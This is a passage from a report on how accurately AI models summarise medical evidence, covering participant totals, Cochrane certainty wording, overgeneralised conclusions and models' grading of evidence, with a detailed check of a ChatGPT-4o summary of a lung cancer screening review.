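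A trial may have a third group taking a drug that the review doesn't cover, so the trial's own total is larger than the number that belongs in the review. In a crossover trial the same people try both treatments in turn, so adding the two groups counts everyone twice. When reviewers update an older review, the total may cover all the studies or only the new ones. Claude 2 made a minor error of this general kind in the AHRQ test when it reported all the evidence in an updated review without separating what the update had added. In surgery the unit may not be a person. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had to record both the number of patients and the number of knees.

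*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson, 2025) describes a test in which a customised ChatGPT extracted facts from 20 studies. When it inserted wrong information, the information usually came from another part of the paper. Several of these errors concerned sample size, such as giving the number of people at the start of a study as the number at follow-up. A program that checks only whether each number occurs somewhere in the source, like the one Flores and Cohan wrote, would miss such an error.

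People make these mistakes too. *Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurately human reviewers and small open models found the number of participants randomised, using 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. Most of the models, and a single human reviewer, were right about 94% of the time. When an abstract gave only the size of each group and readers had to add up the total, a single reviewer's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points and the individual models' by 3 to 6. So addition doesn't seem to be the models' main difficulty.

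Twenty-two of those abstracts gave no sample size, and the prompt allowed the models to answer "missing". When at least three models had to agree on that answer, they recognised about 90% of the 22. Claude 2 failed in a similar situation. The small models did fairly well, though they only had to answer one narrow question rather than write a summary.

### How often newer models get numbers wrong

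The closest measurements for full summaries come from a newsletter for doctors. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, used OpenAI models to summarise the abstracts of new trials. The sample size was correct in 44.8% of 96 summaries when the prompt was only "Summarize this abstract". It was correct in 85.4% when a detailed prompt listed what to include and told the model to leave out anything the abstract didn't report.

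These figures make the models look worse than they were, because Zorcic and colleagues counted a missing sample size as inaccurate, and a model told only to summarise may well leave it out. With the detailed prompt, only four of the 96 summaries contained information that was not in the abstract. In a later check of 30 summaries from September and October 2025, when the newsletter used GPT-4o mini, one sample size was wrong (3.3%), though with so few summaries the true rate could be as high as 17%. A trial abstract usually has one obvious sample size, while a review has several that a model could pick.

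Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, reported worse results for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which summarised trial records for doctors, patients and insurers. One person scored 51 summaries on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average score for numerical accuracy was 2.29. Williams doesn't give an error rate, but the scores fell 36 points short of full marks in total. Since an imperfect summary could lose one or two points, between 18 and 36 of the summaries had a numerical fault, though some of those faults may have been only slight imprecision.

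The summaries scored even worse on unsupported claims, at 1.55. By the same arithmetic, at least 37 of the 51 contained something that the record didn't fully support, even though the prompt had told the models to use only the record and to acknowledge missing data instead of inferring it. This is a reason not to rely on Ovelman and colleagues' remedy alone, although many of the unsupported claims were probably explanations, not numbers.

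Models do much better when they answer specific questions about one study. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 made no hallucinations or distortions across 75 questions about cancer research papers. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made two errors, one of which was an incomplete count of tissue samples. Vivekanantha and colleagues set GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the harder task of finding 384 details in eight papers on knee surgery. Their results imply that GPT-5.2 was clearly wrong on 25 details and Gemini on 21, or about 6% each, and that other answers were only partly right. Both models were wrong on the same 15 details, so comparing their answers would not expose every error.

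In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026), GPT o4-mini-high scored 99.2% when asked to look up facts about one named trial at a time, including the number of participants. When it drafted a long update to a lymphoma guideline, only 16 of the 26 trial results it cited were correct, with 11 of 13 right in the first half and 5 of 13 in the second. In some cases it attached one real trial's results to another. The model also had to find its own sources for the draft, which is harder than summarising a supplied text, and 13 results per half are too few to say much about the effect of length. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 20 of 23 results right in its draft.

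Many of the errors that remain are numerical. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 hallucinations in models' answers, 25 of which were wrong numerical thresholds. Researchers preparing a randomised comparison of AI-assisted and human-written Cochrane summaries also had to correct numerical errors before the trial started.

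A recent model will therefore usually copy a clearly stated participant total correctly. It is more likely to make an error when it has to choose among several counts or combine many sources. Of these measurements, only those from the 22 rheumatology abstracts show how often a newer model invents a total that its source doesn't give.

### What a total tells the reader

Readers use the participant total to judge how much chance could have affected a result. Suppose 10% of people in an untreated group have a heart attack, against 8% of those who take a drug. The difference is −2 percentage points. For event rates p₁ with the drug and p₂ without it, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

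(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

| People in each group | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 points | −9.9 to +5.9 points |
| 10,000 | −2 points | −2.8 to −1.2 points |

With 100 people in each group, the drug might prevent heart attacks in almost 10 people out of 100 or cause them in almost 6. With 10,000 in each group, the data are consistent only with a modest benefit. The width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the group size, so a hundred times as many people make it ten times narrower. At these event rates, each group needs about 1,600 people before the interval excludes zero.

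If a summary gives only the two percentages and reports a total of 20,000 instead of 200, the reader will mistake a result that could easily be chance for a solid one. Smaller mistakes matter much less. If the asthma review had the same event rates and equal groups, the margin would be ±5.3 points with 450 people analysed and ±5.0 with all 500. Ovelman and colleagues' definition counts both kinds of mistake as major errors, so the number of major errors doesn't show how badly readers were misled.

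Even a correct large total doesn't make the evidence certain. Suppose the drug has no effect and 10% of both groups have a heart attack, but the researchers fail to record a fifth of the heart attacks among people taking the drug. The recorded rates are again 10% and 8%. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval of −2.8 to −1.2 excludes the true difference, which is zero. With 100 in each group, the interval includes it. Adding participants reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias that affects every trial in the same way. Reviewers using GRADE therefore assess risk of bias separately from imprecision.

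A large participant total can also lead readers to overestimate how much the trials show about a rare outcome. If a drug causes a serious harm in 1 person in 10,000, a group of 10,000 people taking it will have one such case on average, and may well have none.

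## One AI-written summary of lung cancer screening checked line by line

An AI-written summary can have the right search date and every participant count correct and still misstate how certain the evidence is. Bardach, Glujovsky and Ciapponi show an example on their 2024 poster, *Experience generating AI-powered plain language summaries from Cochrane SR abstracts*. They gave ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model well behind current ones, the abstract of a Cochrane review and told it to follow Cochrane's guidance for plain language summaries. The poster doesn't include the prompt, so it is unclear whether they gave the model the guidance's table of certainty wording or only its headings.

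The poster doesn't name the review, but the topic and figures match Cochrane's *Impact of computed tomography (CT) on lung cancer screening* (2022, CD013829). The review includes randomised trials of low-dose CT, a scan that shows the lungs in more detail than an X-ray. Most trials enrolled people aged 40 or over who had smoked at least the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years. The control group had no screening in seven trials and chest X-rays in four.

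### The summary against its abstract

Bardach and colleagues didn't publish a check of this summary, so the comparison below was made for this report. It uses Cochrane's wording table to interpret the summary's verbs. In that table, "reduces" on its own means high certainty, "probably reduces" means moderate certainty and "may reduce" means low certainty.

| Claim | AI text | Abstract | Verdict |
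|---|---|---|---|
| Search date | July 2021 | 31 July 2021 | Correct |
| Size of the review | 11 trials, 94,445 people | The same | Correct |
| People analysed for lung cancer deaths | 8 trials, 91,122 people | The same | Correct |
| Effect on lung cancer deaths | 21% fewer | 21% fewer | Correct |
| Certainty about lung cancer deaths | "may reduce", "reduced" (labelled moderate), "likely reduces" | Moderate | Inconsistent |
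| Deaths from any cause | 5% fewer; "may also slightly reduce", then "led to a slight reduction" | 5% fewer, moderate | Figure correct, rating lost |
| Invasive tests | 2.6 times as frequent; "leads to more" | 2.6 times as frequent, moderate | Figure correct, rating lost |
| False positives and recalls, compared with chest X-ray | Higher; labelled low in the results but not in the key messages | Higher, low | Rating half kept |
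| Overdiagnosis | 18%, interval 0 to 36% | The same, low | Figures correct, rating lost |
| Anxiety | "slightly lower", labelled low | Lower, low | Rating kept, "slightly" added |
| Deaths within 60 days of surgery | Not mentioned | No significant difference, moderate | Omitted |
| Effect on smoking | Not enough data | Not enough data | Correct |
| Older screening methods | "limited effectiveness" | Limited evidence of effectiveness | Meaning changed |
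| Conclusion | Evidence "supports the use of LDCT" | Evidence supports a reduction in lung cancer deaths | Turned into a recommendation |

The date and the counts, which the abstract states plainly, are all correct. ChatGPT-4o also distinguished the 94,445 people in the review from the 91,122 in the analysis of lung cancer deaths.

The trouble is in the words around the numbers.

### One finding at three levels of certainty

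ChatGPT-4o stated the main result three times, and its wording implied a different level of certainty each time. It wrote that screening "may reduce" deaths from lung cancer in the key messages (low certainty) and that it "reduced" them in the results (high certainty). It used "likely reduces" in the conclusions, which implies moderate certainty and is the only wording that matches the review's rating.

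"Reduced" is the more defensible of the two mismatches, because the next sentence gives the certainty of the evidence as moderate and the past tense can be read as a report of what happened in the trials. But Cochrane's guidance doesn't make an exception for the past tense. One of its model answers for moderate certainty is that rapid laboratory tests "probably made little to no difference" to how many people died.

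"Likely" is also acceptable, because Pitcher and colleagues allow qualifiers other than "probably" if the writer uses them consistently throughout the summary. ChatGPT-4o could have written "likely" all three times.

The most serious error is "may reduce", because it appears in the key messages, which are all that some people read. The other verbs in the key messages are also wrong.

| Finding in the key messages | Wording | Certainty it implies | Review's rating |
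|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths from lung cancer | "may reduce" | Low | Moderate |
| Fewer deaths from any cause | "may also slightly reduce" | Low | Moderate |
| More invasive tests | "leads to" | High | Moderate |
| More false positives and recalls | "leads to" | High | Low |

The reviewers were more confident about the fall in deaths than about the rise in false positives, but someone who knows the code would conclude from the summary that the benefits of screening are doubtful and the harms well established. A reader who doesn't know the code may well get the same impression, since "may reduce" sounds weaker than "leads to" in ordinary English.

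A version that follows the certainty ratings is no harder to read: "Screening probably reduces deaths from lung cancer in people over 40 who have smoked heavily, and probably leads to more invasive tests. It may also cause more false alarms than chest X-rays."

One example can't establish why the wording drifted, but the format of the abstract may have contributed. The abstract reports that "there was a reduction in mortality of 21%" and puts the certainty rating in brackets after the figures. A model can copy the 21%, but it has to turn the rating into a verb each time it mentions the result, and nothing in the way it generates text forces the three verbs to agree. The template also puts the key messages near the top. A human writer could still draft them last, but the model writes in order, so it chose their verbs before it had written out the results with their ratings.

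### Ratings that disappeared

The abstract gives certainty ratings for seven outcomes, counting false positives and recalls as one. ChatGPT-4o gave certainty ratings for three of them: lung cancer deaths, false positives and recalls, and anxiety. It reported deaths from any cause, invasive tests and overdiagnosis without their ratings, and left out deaths after surgery.

The limitations section states that certainty varied and that some outcomes had low-certainty evidence, but it doesn't list those outcomes. A reader could easily assume the figure for invasive tests was low-certainty, because the text never mentions its moderate rating. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews, recommends communicating certainty wherever results are reported, including in the abstract and conclusions. The guide is meant for reviews, not lay summaries, but this example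 is a good argument for applying its recommendation to both.

Leaving out deaths after surgery is easier to defend. The analysis covered only 409 people, and its confidence interval ran from 76% fewer deaths to 94% more. The published human-written summary also omits this result.

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. For this result, ChatGPT-4o dropped the low certainty rating but kept the interval of 0 to 36% and pointed out that it indicates uncertainty, so a careful reader is not badly misled. In the key messages, it also explained the 18% as a share of the lung cancers that CT detects. This is probably right, and without it some readers might think that 18 in 100 people screened get an unnecessary diagnosis. But the abstract doesn't specify what the 18% is a share of, so a strict checker would mark the explanation as an inference.

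More recent estimates of overdiagnosis are lower. In *Screening for lung cancer*, Fernández‐Sáenz, de la Torre‐Perez and colleagues (2025) searched for trials up to May 2024. They estimated that 7% of cancers found by CT are overdiagnosed compared with no screening, and 1% compared with chest X-ray. The 7% estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −10% to 24%. They used only trials that followed people for at least six years after screening ended, which gives slow-growing cancers in the unscreened group time to come to light. With shorter follow-up, some cancers that CT merely found early will look like overdiagnosis.

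So the AI text copies the 18% correctly, but the figure itself may be too high. A reader would know to look for something newer from the search date, which the AI text correctly gives as July 2021.

Fernández‐Sáenz and colleagues also show that a short text can word certainty consistently. They write in their abstract that CT "may increase" overdiagnosis compared with no screening (low certainty) and "likely slightly increases" it compared with chest X-ray (moderate certainty).

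### From a finding to a recommendation

The reviewers concluded that the evidence supports a reduction in lung cancer deaths with CT screening in high-risk people. ChatGPT-4o wrote that the evidence "supports the use of LDCT" (low-dose CT) in such people. This wording breaks Cochrane's rule against recommendations because it endorses screening instead of describing its effect.

The model also weakened the warning that followed. The reviewers cautioned that there are "limited data on harms" and a potential for significant overdiagnosis. In the AI text, the harms "must be carefully considered", which is sensible advice but leaves out how little researchers know about them.

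Recommending screening can be reasonable. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, recommends yearly scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and still smoke or quit within the past 15 years, according to *Lung Cancer–Related Mortality and the Impact of Low-Dose Computed Tomography Screening* (Werner and Epling, 2023), an American digest for family doctors. The panel chose to start at 50 to better balance benefits and harms. The AI text gives "over 40" as an example of high risk in its key messages and then supports screening for high-risk groups. A 42-year-old smoker could take this as advice to have a scan, which the panel doesn't recommend at that age.

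The introduction contains a smaller change of meaning. An earlier Cochrane review had found "limited evidence for the effectiveness" of screening with chest X-rays or sputum tests. ChatGPT-4o changed this to evidence that "suggested limited effectiveness", which turns a lack of evidence into evidence that the tests do little. The introduction also includes statements that are not in the abstract, such as that lung cancer often presents at an advanced stage. This one is true, and writers using the template are meant to explain the condition, but it must have come from the model's training.

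The summary also breaks several of the template's rules on form. It has four key messages instead of two or three, reports risk ratios with confidence intervals, and uses labels such as "moderate-certainty evidence". Although the template forbids these labels, they are useful here because a reader could not otherwise tell which of the three verbs to believe.

### How the published human summary compares

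The human authors also wrote that screening "reduced" deaths from lung cancer by 21%. In a separate paragraph at the end, they rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for deaths and moderate to low for other outcomes. Judged by the wording table alone, their main sentence is as wrong as the AI's. The *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* also uses "reduced" with the 21% figure, so this wording is common among experts.

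But the human summary is at least consistent. It states the main result once, with one verb, and its certainty paragraph gives the right rating for that result, so a reader who gets to the end can correct the impression the verb gave.

The AI text is better on some details. It links the low rating to false positives and anxiety, whereas the human authors don't specify which outcomes had low certainty. The human authors also give the 18% for overdiagnosis without its interval, which makes it look far more precise than it is. They don't follow the 2022 template either. Their headings come from an older style, and they use the terms "moderate" and "low-certainty" that Cochrane had advised against earlier that year. They do explain what a false positive is, which ChatGPT-4o does not.

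The most useful number is only in the human summary: 226 people need to undergo screening to prevent one death from lung cancer. Werner and Epling add that this is over an average of 8.8 years. The figure depends on the death rate without screening, p, and on the risk ratio, which is 0.79 here because 21% fewer people died of lung cancer:

number screened per death prevented = 1 / (p × (1 − 0.79))

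For the answer to be 226, p must be about 0.021. That means about 21 in 1,000 people died of lung cancer without CT screening and about 17 in 1,000 died with it. Both "21% fewer deaths" and "4 fewer deaths per 1,000 people" are correct, but they are likely to give readers very different ideas of how much a scan can help them. If p were a tenth as large, as it might be in a group that had smoked much less, the same 21% reduction would mean screening about 2,260 people to prevent one death.

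The abstract gives neither the 226 nor p, so ChatGPT-4o could not have calculated the number. Even a correct 226 recalled from its training text would have counted as a hallucination. ChatGPT-4o's summary omits the figure, which suggests that the model worked from the abstract, even though the published summary was two years old and may have been in its training data. The same goes for the trials' start years, 1991 to 2011, which only the human authors mention.

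Pitcher and colleagues ask writers to present results in numbers as well as words, so that readers can judge for themselves. In one of their examples, 10 in 100 people using nicotine e-cigarettes might stop smoking, compared with 6 in 100 using nicotine replacement. A model can't produce such figures from an abstract that contains only relative effects. Giving it the full review or its table of findings would solve this, and Bardach and colleagues call for a test with full texts.

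Experts can also make mistakes when they convert such figures. Werner and Epling report 363 "unnecessary invasive tests" for every 10,000 people screened and conclude that one person is harmed for about every 44 screened. But 363 in 10,000 is one in 28. The two figures are consistent only if 363 is the total for the screened group. Dividing it by the risk ratio of 2.60 gives about 140 tests per 10,000 people in the control group, so screening added about 223, or one for every 45 people screened. The 44 is therefore probably right and the word "unnecessary" wrong, since some of the 363 tests would have happened anyway. On these figures, screening 226 people prevents one death from lung cancer and leads to about five extra invasive tests.

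### What ten authors thought of their summaries

The lung cancer summary was one of 100 that Bardach and colleagues generated. They chose reviews from 2022, before AI writing tools were in wide use, so that they could assume people had written the published summaries. They used three automatic measures to compare the AI summaries with the published summaries and the abstracts.

On the Flesch Reading Ease score, where higher means easier, the AI and human summaries differed by only 0.5 points (p = 0.689), and both were about 15 points easier than the abstracts. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly 2 points in favour of the human summaries to 3 points in favour of the AI ones. That is narrow on a scale of about 100 points, so the claim that the AI summaries are about as readable as the human ones is sound. The share of rare words was about 2 percentage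 points higher in the AI summaries.

They also scored 9.4 points higher than the human summaries on the writing quality score of Grammarly, a program that checks grammar and style. I wouldn't read much into this, because the technical abstracts also scored 3.7 points higher than the human summaries, and so the score doesn't measure what a lay reader needs. None of the three measures would detect the difference between "may reduce" and "probably reduces".

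Bardach and colleagues relied on the reviews' authors to judge accuracy. They emailed the authors the AI summaries and asked whether the elements of the review question (the people, treatment, comparison and outcomes), the results and the key messages were right, and whether they would use the text for lay readers with minimal edits. Ten authors replied. Six considered the question elements right, five criticised the key messages, and eight said they would use the text with minimal changes. Two sent back new versions based on the AI draft.

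If the ten authors who replied were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be 44% to 97% for the share of authors willing to use the text, and 19% to 81% for the share with criticisms of the key messages. They probably weren't, because people who answer such an email may be unusually interested in AI or unusually annoyed by the draft. If each reply concerned a different summary, 90 of the 100 summaries received no verdict, and the share that their authors would use could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

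Eight of the ten would use the text and five criticised the key messages, so at least three did both. An author willing to use a summary therefore does not necessarily think it is accurate, and may plan to correct it first.

Bardach and colleagues didn't ask about certainty specifically, and they don't say what the five criticisms were. An author might well read "may reduce deaths from lung cancer by approximately 21%", recognise the 21% and approve the sentence without checking whether "may" matches the certainty rating. Bardach and colleagues conclude that the AI text is a solid starting point that needs human editing, and the lung cancer example supports this. Replacing a few verbs, restoring the missing ratings and deleting the recommendation would fix most of it, but an editor would need the review's ratings to know which verbs to replace.

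## Whether models can tell readers how certain the evidence is

ChatGPT-4o wrote that lung cancer screening "may reduce" deaths, even though the abstract it was given included the right certainty rating. The model failed to put into words a rating it had been given, which is a different problem from being unable to judge evidence. Studies test both abilities under similar names, so their results can seem to contradict each other. One found that ChatGPT rewrote 275 Cochrane abstracts without changing how conclusive they were. Another found that open models did no better than chance at grading the evidence for medical claims.

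The table separates three tasks, using an invented finding that a drug prevents strokes.

| Task | What the model receives | Correct output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The result, with "moderate-certainty evidence" beside it | "Moderate certainty" | Leaving the rating out, or taking another outcome's rating |
| Wording | The same | "Probably prevents strokes" | "Prevents strokes" or "may prevent strokes" |
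| Judging | The trials, without a rating | "Moderate certainty" | A rating that careful reviewers would not give |

The abstract of a current Cochrane review must give certainty ratings, so a model summarising the review only has to copy them and put them into words. A model has to judge certainty itself when its source has no ratings, for instance when a chatbot uses individual trials to answer a patient's question about a treatment.

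### Copying a rating from the source

None of the studies below measures how often a model copies GRADE ratings correctly across many reviews. In the lung cancer summary, ChatGPT-4o left out most of the ratings, but those it reported were correct. A rating printed next to a result should be no harder to copy than a clearly stated participant total, so omission is probably a larger risk than miscopying.

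The closest large test measured how well a model recognises the level of certainty in a finished text. In *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort 213 Cochrane summaries from September 2024 to May 2025 into three classes. "Conclusive" meant there was moderate- or high-quality evidence about whether a treatment works or is safe. "Inconclusive" meant the evidence was weak or the review authors wanted more research, and "unclear" meant there was no evidence or no clear conclusion. Two experts classified the same summaries, and a third settled their disagreements.

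GPT-4o matched the final label for 74.2% of the summaries. Answering "inconclusive" every time would have scored 51.6%. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.57, which implies a pₑ of about 0.40.

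The two experts' kappa with each other was 0.57, the same as GPT-4o's kappa with the final labels, and Mijatović and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mirrors expert judgement. That is a little generous, because they compared the experts with each other, not with the final labels. If chance agreement was the same for the experts as for GPT-4o, the experts agreed on about 74% of the summaries. If the third expert also sided with one of them whenever they disagreed, each expert matched the final label about 87% of the time on average, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

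Still, GPT-4o did far better than SciBERT and Longformer, two smaller models that the researchers had trained on older Cochrane summaries. On the new summaries, SciBERT scored 34.3% and Longformer scored 44.1%.

The annotators found it hard to interpret phrases such as "may help" and "probably works" consistently. Cochrane's wording table is meant to settle what such phrases mean, but if trained annotators don't read them as intended, many patients won't either. The test also can't show whether GPT-4o distinguishes "reduces" from "probably reduces", because it puts high and moderate certainty in the same class.

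### Putting the rating into words

In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "certainty illusion" for a mismatch in certainty between a summary and its source. They had GPT-3.5 and an early ChatGPT summarise each of 53 Cochrane review abstracts in four sentences, after removing the authors' conclusions, and medical experts checked the results.

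A model's summary can overstate or understate how certain the evidence is. One abstract reported moderate-certainty evidence that, for people with narrowed arteries in the brain, adding a procedure inside the artery to standard medical treatment raises the short-term risk of stroke and death. The model's summary made this evidence sound low-quality, so it understated the harm.

When ChatGPT received only the review's objectives and main results, fewer than 10% of its summaries had any factual inconsistency. It made more errors when it also received the rest of the abstract. Both models are now far out of date, so the experiment is mainly useful for showing that the problem has existed since chatbots were first used for this work.

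#### The 275 cancer reviews

Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan ran the largest test of wording on Cochrane reviews in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries* (2025). They gave ChatGPT-4 the abstracts of 275 reviews of cancer treatments. For each abstract, they asked for a plain language summary at a sixth-grade reading level, then asked ChatGPT to make that summary more emotional. In a new chat, they asked for a simpler version of the abstract for a lay audience.

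With all three prompts, ChatGPT wrote shorter and more readable texts than the published summaries. The published summaries had a median score of 13.1 on the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. ChatGPT's texts had medians of 8.2, 11.4 and 8.7.

The researchers had already classified the abstracts as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear, much as in the 2026 study, and ChatGPT's versions fell into the same categories under every prompt. This is good evidence that ChatGPT-4 rarely turned a doubtful finding into a firm one or reversed its direction, even when the prompt asked for emotion.

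It is much weaker evidence about certainty wording. If an abstract reports moderate-certainty evidence that a drug lengthens survival, and the summary states that it "lengthens survival", the summary has raised the certainty from moderate to high, but both texts count as "conclusive". A fall from low to very low certainty would also leave the category unchanged. A text could even use the wrong verb and still be labelled "inconclusive", as long as it said more research was needed.

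A perfect match is also a little surprising. The same researcher entered the prompts and classified the outputs, and a colleague independently checked a random 10%. Their agreement was high, with kappas of 0.80 to 1.00, but even at that level two people sometimes disagree about the same text. The test would have been stricter if the person classifying the outputs had not known which abstract each one came from.

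Šuto Pavičić and colleagues did find a change in tone, using a program that counts words associated with confidence and status and combines the counts into a "clout" score. The median score was 50.0 for the published summaries, while the medians for ChatGPT's versions ranged from 67.2 to 80.3, and the emotional version scored highest. A high score doesn't prove that ChatGPT overstated the evidence, because the program measures how confident a text sounds overall, not how certain its findings are. But readers may well trust a text more if it sounds confident, regardless of which verbs it uses.

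#### Broader claims than the source made

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested something close to certainty. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the source. They looked for three changes:

- A finding about particular people becomes a statement about a whole category. A result for young people with type 2 diabetes who took set doses of dulaglutide for 26 weeks became a claim that the drug is "effective and safe".
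- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense fact, as when "did not result in" becomes "does not increase".
- A description becomes advice, like the recommendation in the lung cancer summary.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries by newer models, contained at least one such broad conclusion. The last column is for summaries whose prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

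| Text | Plain request for a summary | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | n/a |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite effect. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies makes them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they didn't test this. The result applies to a general request for accuracy, but a prompt that lists the facts to include can still help, as it did in Zorcic and colleagues' test.

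Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is too favourable to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which performed about as well as ChatGPT-4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts' 20, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5's contained 41, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.047).

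These figures don't measure how often models get GRADE wording wrong, for example by dropping "probably". Cochrane's own table uses general statements in the present tense, such as "X probably reduces the outcome". A summary that correctly changes an abstract's report that deaths "were lower" to "probably reduces deaths" therefore counts as overgeneralised. Many of the broad conclusions also contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests". The study does show that models readily drop limits on who was studied and for how long, which can make evidence look more applicable than it is.

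Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a digest aimed at doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Press officers might have done worse than these experts, who were writing for colleagues.

#### When the abstract is firmer than the article

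A faithful summary can still sound too certain if its source does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to assess 14,149 articles from eight journals. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion.

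The claims were weakest in the discussion in six of the eight journals, all except those for the humanities and the social sciences. In the health journal, the claims were strongest in the abstract. A model that reads only abstracts, perhaps because the articles are behind a paywall, would therefore miss some of the authors' caution.

This is an inference, because Thelwall gave the model whole articles, all from one publisher's journals, and didn't ask it for summaries. The risk is probably smaller for summaries of Cochrane reviews, whose abstracts include certainty ratings, than for chatbot answers based on the abstracts of ordinary trials.

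### Judging the evidence from the studies

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies that Cochrane reviewers had used and asked them 284 questions based on 100 reviews. Each question compared an outcome under two treatments, and the possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" meant that the reviewers had analysed the data but could not draw a definite conclusion.

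The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' answers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They tended to choose definite answers that looked plausible.

Accuracy also fell as the reviewers' certainty rating fell. The models seem to have taken the studies' results more or less at face value, which works when the evidence is sound. Polzak and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the models to describe each study's design and participants and to grade the evidence before answering, but accuracy still fell with the certainty rating.

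They also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular because they decided whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. A question that was easy for the model was therefore likely to count as one with full agreement.

The score of 62.4% probably understates what the models could do. Only 114 of the 329 studies were available in full, and an abstract often leaves out details that reviewers need to judge bias, such as how the researchers concealed who would get which treatment. Competent reviewers can also disagree about whether a result shows "no difference" or an "uncertain effect", and Polzak and colleagues had no second group of experts answer the questions. But none of this would explain why the models so consistently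 avoided the uncertain answer.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-5, which often gave a confident answer where a Cochrane review was uncertain. GPT-5 classified the quality of the evidence correctly in 38.8% of cases, compared with 32.1% for the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 did well when a review had found an effect and poorly when there was no evidence for one.

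Memory may explain some of these results. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was about 50% on reviews with fewer than 10 citations and nearly 80% on those with more than 100, and both models improved substantially when they received supporting text. Highly cited reviews probably appear often in the training text. So the 38.8% may partly measure whether GPT-5 could recall a rating, and it doesn't show how well the model would judge the trials if it were given them.

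#### Risk of bias on its own

Other researchers have tested only the assessment of risk of bias, for which Cochrane has a standard tool.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared models' overall risk-of-bias judgements with those in Cochrane reviews. The judgements matched in 57.5% of cases for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and in 70% for the effect of sticking to it. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, ChatGPT-4o did better than chance. It agreed with human reviewers on overall risk much more often than some pairs of human reviewers had agreed with each other in earlier studies, but clearly less often than the best pairs, which agreed roughly 80% of the time.

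These results are more encouraging than GPT-5's 38.8%, probably because the models had the trial report and a fixed list of questions. But risk of bias is only one part of a certainty rating. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) covers tools for several steps of a review, including generating certainty ratings. Guyatt, who also led the Core GRADE series, says the tools are clearly promising but considers none of them trustworthy, affordable and easy enough to use for widespread adoption.

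### Grades stated at chance by 22 open models

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, ran the largest test of whether models can judge how certain evidence is. It covered 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Tayebi Arasteh asked each model to grade the support for short medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low, and also examined whether the model's internal calculations contained information about the grade that its answers left out.

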